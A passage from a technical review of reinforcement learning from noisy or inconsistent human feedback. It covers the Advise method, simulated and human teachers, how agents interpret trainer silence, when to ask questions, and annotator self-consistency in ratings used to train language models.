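is the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. At C = 0.5 the verdict is a coin toss and provides nothing. The first few errors are the most expensive, since a teacher who is right 90% of the time already provides only about half as much information per verdict as a perfect one.

These numbers apply to a single question, and a task usually contains many. Suppose the sorting robot had one such question to settle in each of its twelve states. A perfect teacher would settle them all with 12 verdicts. A teacher with C = 0.75 would give nine verdicts per state, or 108 in total, and the robot would have only about a 55% chance of getting all twelve right. Raising that chance to about 96% would take 25 verdicts per state, or 300 in total.

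### When bad advice ends the attempt

Cruz and colleagues provide evidence for the fourth premise. Their simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. It earned 1 point for finishing and lost 0.01 for each ordinary step. If it made certain mistakes, such as wiping the spot where the cup stood, it lost 1 point and the attempt ended. The difference between finishing and failing was therefore 2 points, equal to the penalty for 200 extra steps.

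The teacher, a program that had already learned the task, recommended actions. The researchers varied how often the teacher gave advice, how often the advice was correct, and how often the learner followed it, which they call obedience. They trained 100 learners at each setting.

When learners received advice on a quarter of their steps, its accuracy strongly affected how well they did. Learners whose advice was correct 75% of the time did not do significantly better than those that learned alone, and at 80% they still behaved much like lone learners. At 95%, they did about as well as with perfect advice. When advice was always correct, even learners that followed only a quarter of it did much better than those that learned alone, although advice then determined only about 6% of their actions.

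Advice with an accuracy of 0.8 helped surprisingly little. The robot had seven possible actions. If all seven are equally likely to be right, and wrong advice is equally likely to name any of the other six, each piece of advice provides about 1.6 of the 2.8 bits needed to identify the right action. But these learners didn't store advice or compare it with earlier advice. They followed each piece once and learned from the resulting reward, so they couldn't use correct advice to overrule wrong advice. The result shows how much errors harm a learner that simply follows advice, and they should do less harm to a learner that treats the same advice as evidence.

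More frequent advice didn't help either, and at an accuracy of 0.75 rewards fell slightly. The more advice the robot follows, the more likely it is that some of it is wrong. If a task takes ten steps and the robot follows advice on all of them, its chance of receiving no wrong advice is roughly 6% at an accuracy of 0.75 and 60% at 0.95. With advice on a quarter of the steps, the chances are roughly 52% and 88%. The robot's actual chances of success were better, because many wrong actions only cause a detour, but correct advice still has to make up for the attempts that wrong advice ruins.

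When advice was often wrong, less obedient learners did better. In this experiment, lowering obedience works much like giving advice less often. A learner that receives advice at every step and follows a quarter of it acts on as much advice as one that receives it at a quarter of the steps and always follows it. The learners ignored advice at random, so they rejected good and bad advice at the same rate. Cruz and colleagues suggest that obedience should depend on what the learner knows about its current state. LUNAA later used a similar approach.

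### Treating feedback as evidence or as reward

Griffith and colleagues used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger to test learners that do keep a record of feedback. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets without being caught by a ghost, and in Frogger it had to cross a road while avoiding cars and water. The agent gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for losing. A program with access to the best action in every state labeled some of the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and a set share of these labels were incorrect.

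They compared Advise with three methods that turn each verdict into a positive or negative reward:

- Reward shaping adds this reward to the one from the game.
- Action biasing leaves the game's reward alone, but adds the feedback to the agent's Q-values when it chooses an action.
- Control sharing sometimes lets the feedback alone choose the action.

The table shows how much each method improved the total reward over 300 games, with Pac-Man first and Frogger second. Zero means the agent did no better than the same agent without feedback, and 1 is the maximum. The third column is the frequency of feedback times the information per verdict.

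| Frequency | C | Bits per action | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.007 | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

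(The paper's own table swaps the frequency and accuracy settings of the last two cases, but its discussion of the results makes clear which is which.)

The information measure predicts Advise's results quite well. Perfect feedback on a tenth of the actions helped Advise far more than feedback on every action with C = 0.55. At that accuracy, settling a single yes-or-no question takes a majority vote of about 270 verdicts. Advise learned almost nothing from the C = 0.55 feedback but wasn't harmed by it, while all three other methods did worse with it than with no feedback in at least one game.

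Inconsistent feedback slows learning partly because an agent can keep collecting rewards for praise. Griffith and colleagues found that reward shaping, which converts feedback into rewards, could leave the agent in an endless loop when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near. In Frogger, the researchers avoided such loops only by making the feedback reward very small.

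The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. The researchers gave Advise the true value of C in every case, but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when feedback got worse. They also tested different sizes for the reward that action biasing assigns to each verdict. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 worked well at C = 0.8, but at C = 0.55 it made learning far slower than without feedback, and a reward of zero was best. With a reward of zero, action biasing would have matched Advise on the worst teacher by ignoring the feedback. Action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man at C = 0.8.

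A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, questioned the claim that Advise doesn't turn feedback into a value, since it counts "right" and "wrong" labels and calculates with the difference. The objection to the wording is fair. Advise's practical advantage is a principled way to decide how much weight to give each count. With the other methods, a designer has to find the settings by trial and error, and the right settings change with both the task and the teacher. When the researchers enlarged Frogger and kept the old settings, the other three methods had almost no effect, while Advise still sped up learning.

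### When the agent misjudges its teacher

In practice, the agent is not given the value of C. Griffith and colleagues therefore kept the true value at 0.8, gave feedback on half of the actions, and set Advise's estimate to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. An estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, and the agent learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value in both games.

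The formula explains much of this. If the agent assumes that the teacher is never wrong, a lead of one verdict makes it certain, so it follows the majority. That works well when there are many verdicts and most are correct. But if feedback is rare, the agent relies on the first verdict, which here is wrong one time in five. An agent that has wrongly ruled out the best action may also stop trying it, so the teacher has no chance to correct the error. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy for this reason when feedback is infrequent, and recommend an estimate slightly above the true value.

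This advice is risky if the teacher might be much worse than expected. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated the test in Pac-Man with the assumed value of C fixed at 0.8 and true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agents did poorly whenever the teacher was worse than assumed. Agents that estimated C during training did well at all four levels, though agents given the true value did better still.

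These agents could tell a teacher with C = 0.2 from one with C = 0.8 because they also learned from the game's reward. The algorithm starts from the agent's current policy, which is based on that reward, and estimates the best actions and the teacher's accuracy together. If the teacher keeps criticising actions that earn points, the estimate of C falls. As with REPaIR, this only works if the reward is correct.

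Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply a similar idea to comparisons from several teachers, without using environmental reward. They take the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B and multiply the difference in predicted reward by a trust value α for each teacher k:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

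The agent learns the rewards together with a trust value, α, for each teacher. If a teacher mostly agrees with the current reward model, α rises. If the teacher answers at random, α tends towards zero, and that teacher's comparisons have little influence. If the teacher consistently prefers the worse clip, α becomes negative, which reverses the teacher's preferences and makes them useful.

Reversing every trust value and every reward would fit the comparisons equally well, so the method assumes that reliable teachers outnumber the adversarial ones. In synthetic tests where this was true, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time. It also produced good policies on four simulated robot tasks where an agent that weighted all teachers equally failed. Like Advise, however, it gives each teacher a single value that applies in every state.

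### Errors that more feedback does not remove

The majority-vote calculation assumes that each verdict has an independent chance of being wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet made the same assumption in his jury theorem of 1785, under which a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right majority decision if each juror is right more often than not. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) reviews this and related results about when groups make good decisions.

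Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the assumption that jurors' verdicts are independent often fails, arguably in every courtroom case. Jurors all see the same evidence, so if it is misleading, it misleads them together. One person's repeated verdicts on an action have the same weakness, since they usually rest on a single belief.

The difference this makes is large. The table compares three teachers who are all right 80% of the time. The first slips at random. The second is always wrong in one state out of ten and slips about 11% of the time elsewhere. The third is always wrong in two states out of ten and never slips. The figures are the share of states in which the majority is wrong:

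| Teacher | 1 verdict per state | 7 verdicts | 25 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 20% | 3.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Both kinds of error | 20% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Fixed errors only | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The robot gets most of the possible benefit from the second teacher's first seven verdicts. Later verdicts mostly waste the teacher's time, and the robot grows more confident in its remaining errors, which makes those errors harder to correct.

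Errors that cluster can also do less harm than random ones. Suppose a teacher always judges half of the questions correctly and guesses on the other half. Their accuracy is 75%, which would give 0.19 bits per verdict if errors were equally likely on every question. But half of their verdicts provide a full bit and the other half provide nothing, so the average is 0.5 bits. If either answer would do on the questions where they guess, the guesses hardly matter. The average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much errors will harm the agent's learning, unless it is also clear where they occur and how much each one matters.

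### Simulated teachers with more realistic mistakes

Most experiments on noisy feedback still use random errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics (2026)* models accidental mistakes by reversing labels with a fixed probability, and also includes simulated teachers who skip questions or give more weight to the end of a clip. *COLLIE (2026)* is a little more realistic because it assigns random labels only to states near the boundary of a dangerous area, where a person might be unsure. It reports that its method remained robust.

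Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random errors with several kinds that depend on what the teacher is looking at. Simulated robots learned to walk or run from comparisons between clips, and a program gave the wrong answer to between 10% and 40% of them. The learner used RIME, a filter that looks for comparisons that disagree strongly with its predictions and reverses some of them. These are average final scores for two of the three robots:

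| Robot and type of error | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker, predicted near-ties | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Cheetah, random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Cheetah, similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Cheetah, predicted near-ties | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

In the "similar clips" rows, the teacher is more likely to make a mistake when the two clips show similar behaviour. In the "near-ties" rows, the teacher makes its mistakes on comparisons where the learner predicts almost equal rewards for the two clips.

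Scores fall steeply in every row as the error rate rises, which supports the basic argument. The effect of structured errors is less clear. Errors on near-ties sharply lowered the cheetah's scores, probably because the filter can't detect an error when it has no firm prediction to compare it with. For the walker at a 40% error rate, confusing similar clips lowered scores much less than random errors did. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips deserve similar rewards, so choosing the wrong one doesn't distort the reward model much.

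They also report that at the 10% level, structured errors led to lower scores than random ones in 83% of cases. But this counts differences as small as 642 against 652, when each figure is an average of only five runs whose scores typically varied by 65 points or more. A more useful finding is that RIME, which filters out errors, often failed to outperform all three alternatives, even though none of them had a mechanism for removing errors. Across the types and rates of error, this happened in 94% of cases for the cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the third robot. Modelling errors helps if the model is roughly right, but a filter built for random errors can lose its advantage when the errors have a pattern.

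In one case, the teacher was a language model that can read images, and the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The smallest model tested chose the wrong image in 46% of comparisons. If those errors were random, each comparison would provide about 0.005 bits of information. The agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well, scoring −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. Most of the model's errors involved images that looked alike, and it could still distinguish a nearly upright pole from a falling one. But on a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, the same model was wrong about as often and the agent failed.

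### Inconsistency in when people intervene

Researchers rarely measure how often real teachers contradict themselves before estimating how much this slows learning. *GAINS* is a partial exception. Two people watched 100 videos of a robot failing at a task, viewing each video five times, and marked when they would take over. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For the less consistent person, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

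The learning algorithm subtracts a point for the action just before each intervention, so if the person takes over at a different moment each time, the penalty falls on different actions, including some that were harmless. An ordinary learner averages these outcomes into one Q-value. *GAINS* instead has the robot predict the range of returns an action might lead to and prefer actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. On the simulated task of arranging boxes, its robot succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than a robot using an earlier method that also learns from interventions.

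Most of this gain probably doesn't come from handling inconsistency. Success fell by about 13 points without the cautious choice of actions, and by 31 without a change to the loss function that helps the robot learn from rare successes. That change would probably help even if people always intervened at the same moment. The experiment also didn't vary how consistent the operators were, so it can't show how much inconsistent timing slows learning.

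### Teaching by people instead of programs

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested Advise's method with 26 volunteers. They watched recorded games of Pac-Man and marked actions as correct or bad. The researchers set C to 0.7 and compared the volunteers with a program that knew one winning strategy. The agents would eventually have learned to win without help, so the average score over 1,000 training games mainly reflects how fast they learned:

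| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

Feedback from people improved the agent's score twice as much as feedback from the program on the first board, and more than three times as much on the second. The researchers had predicted that the program would be the better teacher, but it called good moves "bad" because they didn't belong to its own strategy, while people approved of several ways to win.

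The study didn't measure how accurate the volunteers were, and Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again. The program was also a flawed standard, but most simulations in this field measure a teacher's errors against a single best policy, as it did. By that measure, a volunteer who praised a second safe route around the ghost was making a mistake, even though the praise helped the agent learn faster.

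## What makes feedback unambiguous, and why that helps

Whether that praise was a mistake depends on what the volunteer meant by "correct". It could mean "this is a good move" or "this is the best move", and a button press doesn't show which. Feedback is unambiguous if it has only one reasonable reading on four points:

- Which action it concerns. "No" may refer to the box, or to how the robot held the mug on the way there.
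- Whether it approves. "That'll do" can express satisfaction or resignation.
- By what standard. "Bad" may mean the wrong box, or the right box reached too slowly.
- What silence means. A person who says nothing may be pleased, displeased or out of the room.

"Reasonable" leaves some room for judgement. A practical test is whether two people who know the task and what the teacher was told would read the feedback the same way.

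Consistent feedback can fail this test. If the two-box robot drops a heavy mug from a height into the left box ten times, and the person says "no" every time, the record contains no contradiction, but the robot can't determine whether the problem is the box or the drop. Feedback can also pass the test and be wrong, as when the person says "heavy mugs belong in the left box" but they belong in the right one. A mistake stated clearly is at least easier to find, because the robot can compare a specific claim about boxes with its score.

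### One "no" and three suspects

Suppose the robot lifts a full mug by its rim, carries it over a laptop and puts it in the left box. The person says "no". If exactly one of these actions was wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the robot has three possibilities to consider. "No, not over the laptop" tells it which action was wrong. Naming the action therefore adds log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, which is more than even a perfect teacher provides by answering a yes-or-no question.

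The gain is smaller if the robot already has a good guess about which action was wrong. If people usually comment on the latest action, the one involving the box might have an 80% chance of being the mistake and the other two actions 10% each. Naming the action then adds about 0.9 bits of information. The robot could also find the mistake without the person naming it, by repeating the task and changing one action at a time, but that takes up to two more attempts with a full mug and a laptop.

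A misread "no" can also make consistent feedback look contradictory in the robot's record. Suppose the person objected to the laptop route, but the robot recorded the objection against the left box. Next time, it goes around the laptop and uses the left box again, and the person says "good". The record now shows one "bad" and one "good" for the left box, although the person never objected to it. Advise would calculate a 50% chance that the box is right, when the single "good" should have raised it to 80% (for C = 0.8). A robot that estimates people's reliability from how often they contradict themselves would also rate this person as less reliable because of its own error.

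### What a teacher's silence means

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual dog to chase away rats, which could appear in 12 places. After each action, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 93 of 227 sessions, trainers usually responded to both right and wrong actions. In 125, they usually rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, so silence meant disapproval. In 6, they usually punished wrong actions and ignored right ones, so silence meant approval. In the other 3, they rarely responded at all.

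The researchers recruited some participants through dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Mechanical Turk workers who trained the same dog responded to both kinds of action in 85% of sessions and mainly rewarded in only 14%.

To interpret silence, Loftin and colleagues assume that a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right, and μ₋ after one that seems wrong:

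$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

The table shows what silence implies about an action that was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, with ε = 0.05:

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Chance that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
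| Mainly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Mainly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |

An explicit reward would raise the chance to 95%, so silence from a trainer with a strong habit is nearly as informative as explicit feedback. The algorithm infers the habit from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. It then scores each action much as Advise does, by subtracting the number of punishments from the number of rewards, but adds a term for silences. With the numbers above, each silence from a trainer who mainly rewards counts against the action about 60% as much as a punishment.

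In a study where most participants had experience with dogs, this algorithm learned all 12 correct responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. In a simulated grid world with a trainer who mainly rewarded, an agent that inferred the trainer's habit took 69 steps on average, and one that ignored silence took 153. An agent that assumed the opposite habit failed to learn in most runs. A designer who doesn't know what silence means should therefore ignore it rather than guess.

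Habits can also change during training. One participant rewarded every correct response at first and later only some of them, while ignoring errors throughout, so silence gradually stopped meaning "wrong". The algorithm assumes a fixed habit, so it would misinterpret the later silences. The explicit feedback was quite accurate, with an estimated error rate of 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies, so in this easy task silence may have been a bigger problem than wrong button presses.

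Telling teachers how the agent would interpret their silence didn't help in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, whose volunteers were silent 30% of the time. After a round without such instructions, the researchers told half of the volunteers that silence would mean "no mistake" and the other half that it would mean "could have done better". Average scores on the two boards were 462 and 413 before the instructions. Afterward, they were 447 and 371 when silence meant approval, and 459 and 410 when it meant disapproval.

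This may be partly because the instructions changed more than the meaning of silence. Volunteers in the "no mistake" group were also told to press "correct" only if they were sure the move was the best one, a stricter standard than before.

### Corrections that come late or fit two rules

Words usually make feedback clearer, but a full sentence can still have two readings. *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021) studied a simulated agent that stacks ten coloured blocks and learns the rules from corrections. "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks" could mean that every red block needs a blue one under it, or that every blue block needs a red one on top. If the agent has just put a red block on a green one, and the teacher points at the tower, only the first reading explains the correction.

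But the agent doesn't know at first what "red" looks like. When it can't work out which rule the teacher meant, it asks whether the top block is red. Either answer settles this and gives the agent an example for learning the colour.

This works if the teacher corrects every mistake immediately, so that "no" always refers to the latest action and silence means approval. Appelgren and Lascarides also tested a simulated teacher who missed some mistakes and corrected some actions that were fine, as a person might when they notice an earlier mistake late. One agent assumed every correction was accurate. When it could not reconcile the corrections, it discarded everything the teacher had said about that tower. A second agent recorded that the teacher had said "no", but treated it as uncertain whether the latest action was the mistake.

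With teacher error rates of up to 25%, the second agent made fewer mistakes and was much less likely to fail completely. The two agents did equally well when the teacher's only errors were overlooking mistakes that would make the tower impossible to finish later, because every correction they received was then accurate. The second agent had the teacher's true error rates, which a real agent would have to estimate.

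### "Wrong" or "not my way"

A teacher who knows several good solutions may approve of all of them or insist on one. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues compared such teachers in a grid world with two equally short routes to the goal, one lined with pits. One simulated teacher approved of both routes. Another preferred the route along the pits and called the first step towards the safe route "bad", although it was just as good.

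The stubborn teacher, who approved of only one route, taught better. Its agents' average reward was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible after about 109 episodes, compared with 177 for the teacher who approved of both routes. The agent needed only one route, and the misleading "bad" feedback kept it from spending time on a second. This differs from Cederborg's Pac-Man result, where people who approved of several strategies taught better than a program that knew one. Sahni and colleagues conclude that the best approach depends on the task. An agent that has learned to treat a workable route as wrong could also have trouble if the preferred route is later blocked.

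Another teacher knew only one route and said nothing when the agent left it. This silence meant neither approval nor disapproval, but an agent trying to infer whether its teacher tends to reward or punish could easily misread it.

### How well untrained people teach

The choice of examples can create the same problem as the unexplained "no". In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) asked people to use paper shapes to teach a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle above a square. The robot had to learn that only three of the six features mattered, and that the size of each piece and the colour of the square did not.

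After one example of a house, 64 rules are possible, because each feature may or may not matter. A second house that differs in every irrelevant feature leaves eight. The teacher can then show three things that aren't houses, each differing from a house in one relevant feature, which leaves four rules, then two, then one, for a total of five examples. If the teacher instead changes all three relevant features at once, the robot can rule out only one of the eight rules, because any of the changes could be the reason the result isn't a house. That example provides about 0.2 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when only one relevant feature changes.

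Few people taught this way on their own. Of 24 untrained teachers, only two ever changed all the irrelevant features at once, and just over a third of their examples of things that weren't houses were as informative as possible. Six people gave enough examples to determine the rule, and they needed about 11 on average.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a virtual robot one concept, then received instructions and taught it another. Ten were asked to use as few examples as possible, which barely changed the kinds of examples they chose. The other ten got step-by-step instructions for the best strategy. Among those whose robots learned to classify everything correctly, the teaching took about three steps with the strategy and seven without it, counting the questions people asked to test the robot.

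But only one of the ten fully specified the rule in five examples, and only three ever did. They usually knew to change one feature at a time, but then changed the same feature again, for example by trying another colour, instead of moving on to the next. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people provide the positive examples, which they do well, and that the robot ask about the rest.

### Asking about conflicting feedback

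*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) presents ICREATe, a learner that asks for help when it has too little feedback or when its feedback conflicts. To detect a lack of feedback, it uses a neural network with several branches that each output an action. If these actions differ, the situation is probably new.

Another branch predicts whether the policy will fail to match the teacher's feedback. If the teacher has demonstrated two different actions in the same state, the policy can match only one, so this branch learns to predict a mismatch there. It can also detect a conflict between two forms of feedback, such as when the teacher demonstrates using the left box and then punishes the agent for using it. It sometimes flags a state that the policy hasn't learned yet, but extra feedback is useful there too.

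In ICREATe, silence counts as approval only while the robot is asking, and only after about 1.3 seconds, by which time 95% of reactions should have arrived. The teacher can also signal that they are busy or don't know.

In a simulated pole-balancing task, a program acted as the teacher and gave wrong corrections 40% of the time. ICREATe scored 189, close to the maximum, while a similar method that asks only about unfamiliar situations scored 108. Without the rule about silence, ICREATe scored 129.

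Celemin and Kober then asked 14 people without a technical background to train five versions in a skiing game, for ten minutes each. A smiley appeared on the screen when the agent wanted feedback. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Version | Score | Pieces of feedback | Mental demand (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −15,387 | 14,473 | 68.2 |
| Asks about unfamiliar situations | −10,872 | 13,196 | 58.9 |
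| Asks about conflicting feedback | −8,554 | 12,049 | 44.6 |
| Asks about both | −7,752 | 10,432 | 42.5 |
| Asks about both and uses silence | −7,034 | 9,240 | 41.4 |

The last version halved the distance from zero with 36% less feedback. Asking about conflicts also helped more than asking about unfamiliar situations. These are averages from a small group, without significance tests, but the score, the amount of feedback and the mental demand all improved at every step. People were most satisfied with the version that asked only about conflicts, and found the agent slightly more irritating when it asked about both conflicts and unfamiliar situations.

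### When a question is worth its cost

Every question takes time and attention, so a robot shouldn't ask about everything it is unsure of. Suppose it earns 10 points for the correct box and loses 10 for the wrong one. If it is right with probability p, it can expect 20p − 10 points. If it asks a person with accuracy C and follows the answer, it can expect 20C − 10. The value of asking is therefore

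$$20\,(C - p) \quad \text{if } C > p, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

A robot that is 60% sure which of two boxes is better gains 6 points by asking someone who is right 90% of the time. A robot that is already 95% sure gains nothing from a single answer, because it should keep its own choice whatever the person says. If the same choice will come up ten times, the answer may be worth up to 60 points, so it is best to ask about recurring choices early. If both boxes are equally good, the answer is worth nothing, however uncertain the robot is.

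*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler rule, and asks about the actions that the agent is most uncertain about. After each episode, the agent combines earlier feedback with the rewards it has received to estimate the probability p that each action it took was the best of the N available. It then rescales this probability,

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}$$

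and asks about the actions for which the uncertainty H(p′) is highest. With four actions, one that has a 25% chance of being the best gets the maximum of 1 bit, because the agent knows nothing about it. At 70% the uncertainty is 0.54 bits, and at 97% it is 0.08. Without the rescaling, it would peak at 50%, when the agent already has considerable evidence in favour of the action.

The agent estimates accuracy separately for each trainer as it learns, so it can give less weight to the unreliable ones.

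The researchers tested the method with four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table shows a measure of how fast the agent learned in the games and, for blood sugar control, how much of the training period a simulated diabetes patient spent in the healthy range.

| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
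| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Frozen Lake, most restricted map | 0 | 19 | 26 |
| Blood sugar, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Blood sugar, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Blood sugar, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. Choosing the questions well added another 5 to 8 percentage points for the patients, but almost nothing in Taxi or on the open Frozen Lake map. The researchers suggest that when many routes work, an agent is often uncertain only because several actions are acceptable. This fits the calculation above, in which a question about two equally good options has no value. The method would probably improve if it also accounted for how bad a wrong choice would be. The tests involved no real people, and the scores include no penalty for the effort of answering.

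### Letting people say "I don't know"

Asking for a clear verdict can backfire if the person doesn't have one. Suppose a teacher is always right about six states out of ten and guesses in the others. If the only buttons are "good" and "bad", 80% of the teacher's verdicts will be correct, but the robot can't tell which ones are guesses, so each verdict provides only about 0.28 bits. Two guesses about the same action will also disagree half the time, creating contradictions where the teacher never had an opinion.

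If the person can answer "I don't know", the robot gets fewer verdicts but can rely on all of them. Each question then provides 0.6 bits on average, more than twice as much as when the person has to choose. So the objection is a good argument against forcing a choice, but not against asking for clear feedback. "I don't know" can also be clear, because it refers to the action the robot asked about and neither approves nor disapproves of it.

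"I don't know" needs a precise meaning, though, because people may say it when they can't tell which box is right or when either would be fine. If they can't tell, the robot should weigh the mug or ask someone else, but if either is fine, it can pick a box and stop asking. Separate buttons for "can't tell" and "either is fine" would be a simple way to distinguish the two. Christiano's interface for comparing clips similarly let people call two clips equal or decline to compare them.

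An "I don't know" button can't remove mistakes that people are unaware of. The participants who quickly and confidently sorted objects by colour in Scherf's experiment would have had no reason to press it.

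## Contradictions in the ratings used to train language models

A robot's teacher sees the same action many times, but an annotator usually rates each of a language model's outputs only once. These ratings can show that two annotators disagree, but not whether an annotator would rate the same output the same way again.

Disagreement between annotators is a different problem from inconsistency within one annotator. If one annotator always prefers short answers and another always prefers long ones, each is self-consistent, and asking more people would show how common each preference is. But when the same annotator prefers the short answer on Monday and the long one on Thursday, a developer who asked only on Monday has recorded a preference without learning how weak it was.

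Developers rarely pay for the same person to rate the same item twice, since the second rating costs as much as a rating of something new. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found in *Consistency is Key* (2023) that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language-processing research reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers had no annotators, but 56 is still very few.

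### How often annotators reverse themselves

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later:

| Task | Same person, both times | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
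| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

A person's own earlier label predicted their new one only slightly better than a stranger's label did. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the texts chosen for the study, so people would probably contradict themselves less on ordinary text. Every participant agreed with their own earlier labels between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so the contradictions didn't come from just a few careless workers.

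Choices between two chatbot responses are closer to the data that developers train on. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called the response "much better", and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% figure is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. Some of the changed answers may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

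Other judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This test is lenient because two ratings drawn at random would be that close 52% of the time. Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.37 for overall similarity on a scale where 1 is perfect, so people can rate consistently and still disagree with each other.

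Very high self-consistency may be a sign that a language model wrote supposedly human annotations. Shvets also had language models annotate the Sumerian myths, and unlike the human reader, the models started their sequence of labels at the same places in every run. Shvets proposes using this difference to detect model-written annotations, but the comparison covered only one human reader and three texts, so the method still needs testing.

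### Looking for contradictions without repeats

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried to get around the lack of repeated ratings by looking for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

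Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. They counted two prompts as similar if their lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. The threshold was lower for PluriHarms because nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

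| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Share | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% overstates how often people contradict themselves. The 673 cases behind it come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. According to the researchers' own analysis, only three of these pairs make the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful. For example, one asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Someone who rates the second prompt 20 points higher has noticed a real difference, but the 35.7% includes this as an inconsistency. Such ratings make up 106 of the 240 inconsistencies. The three equivalent pairs give a fairer but still substantial estimate, with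 29% of the ratings differing by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

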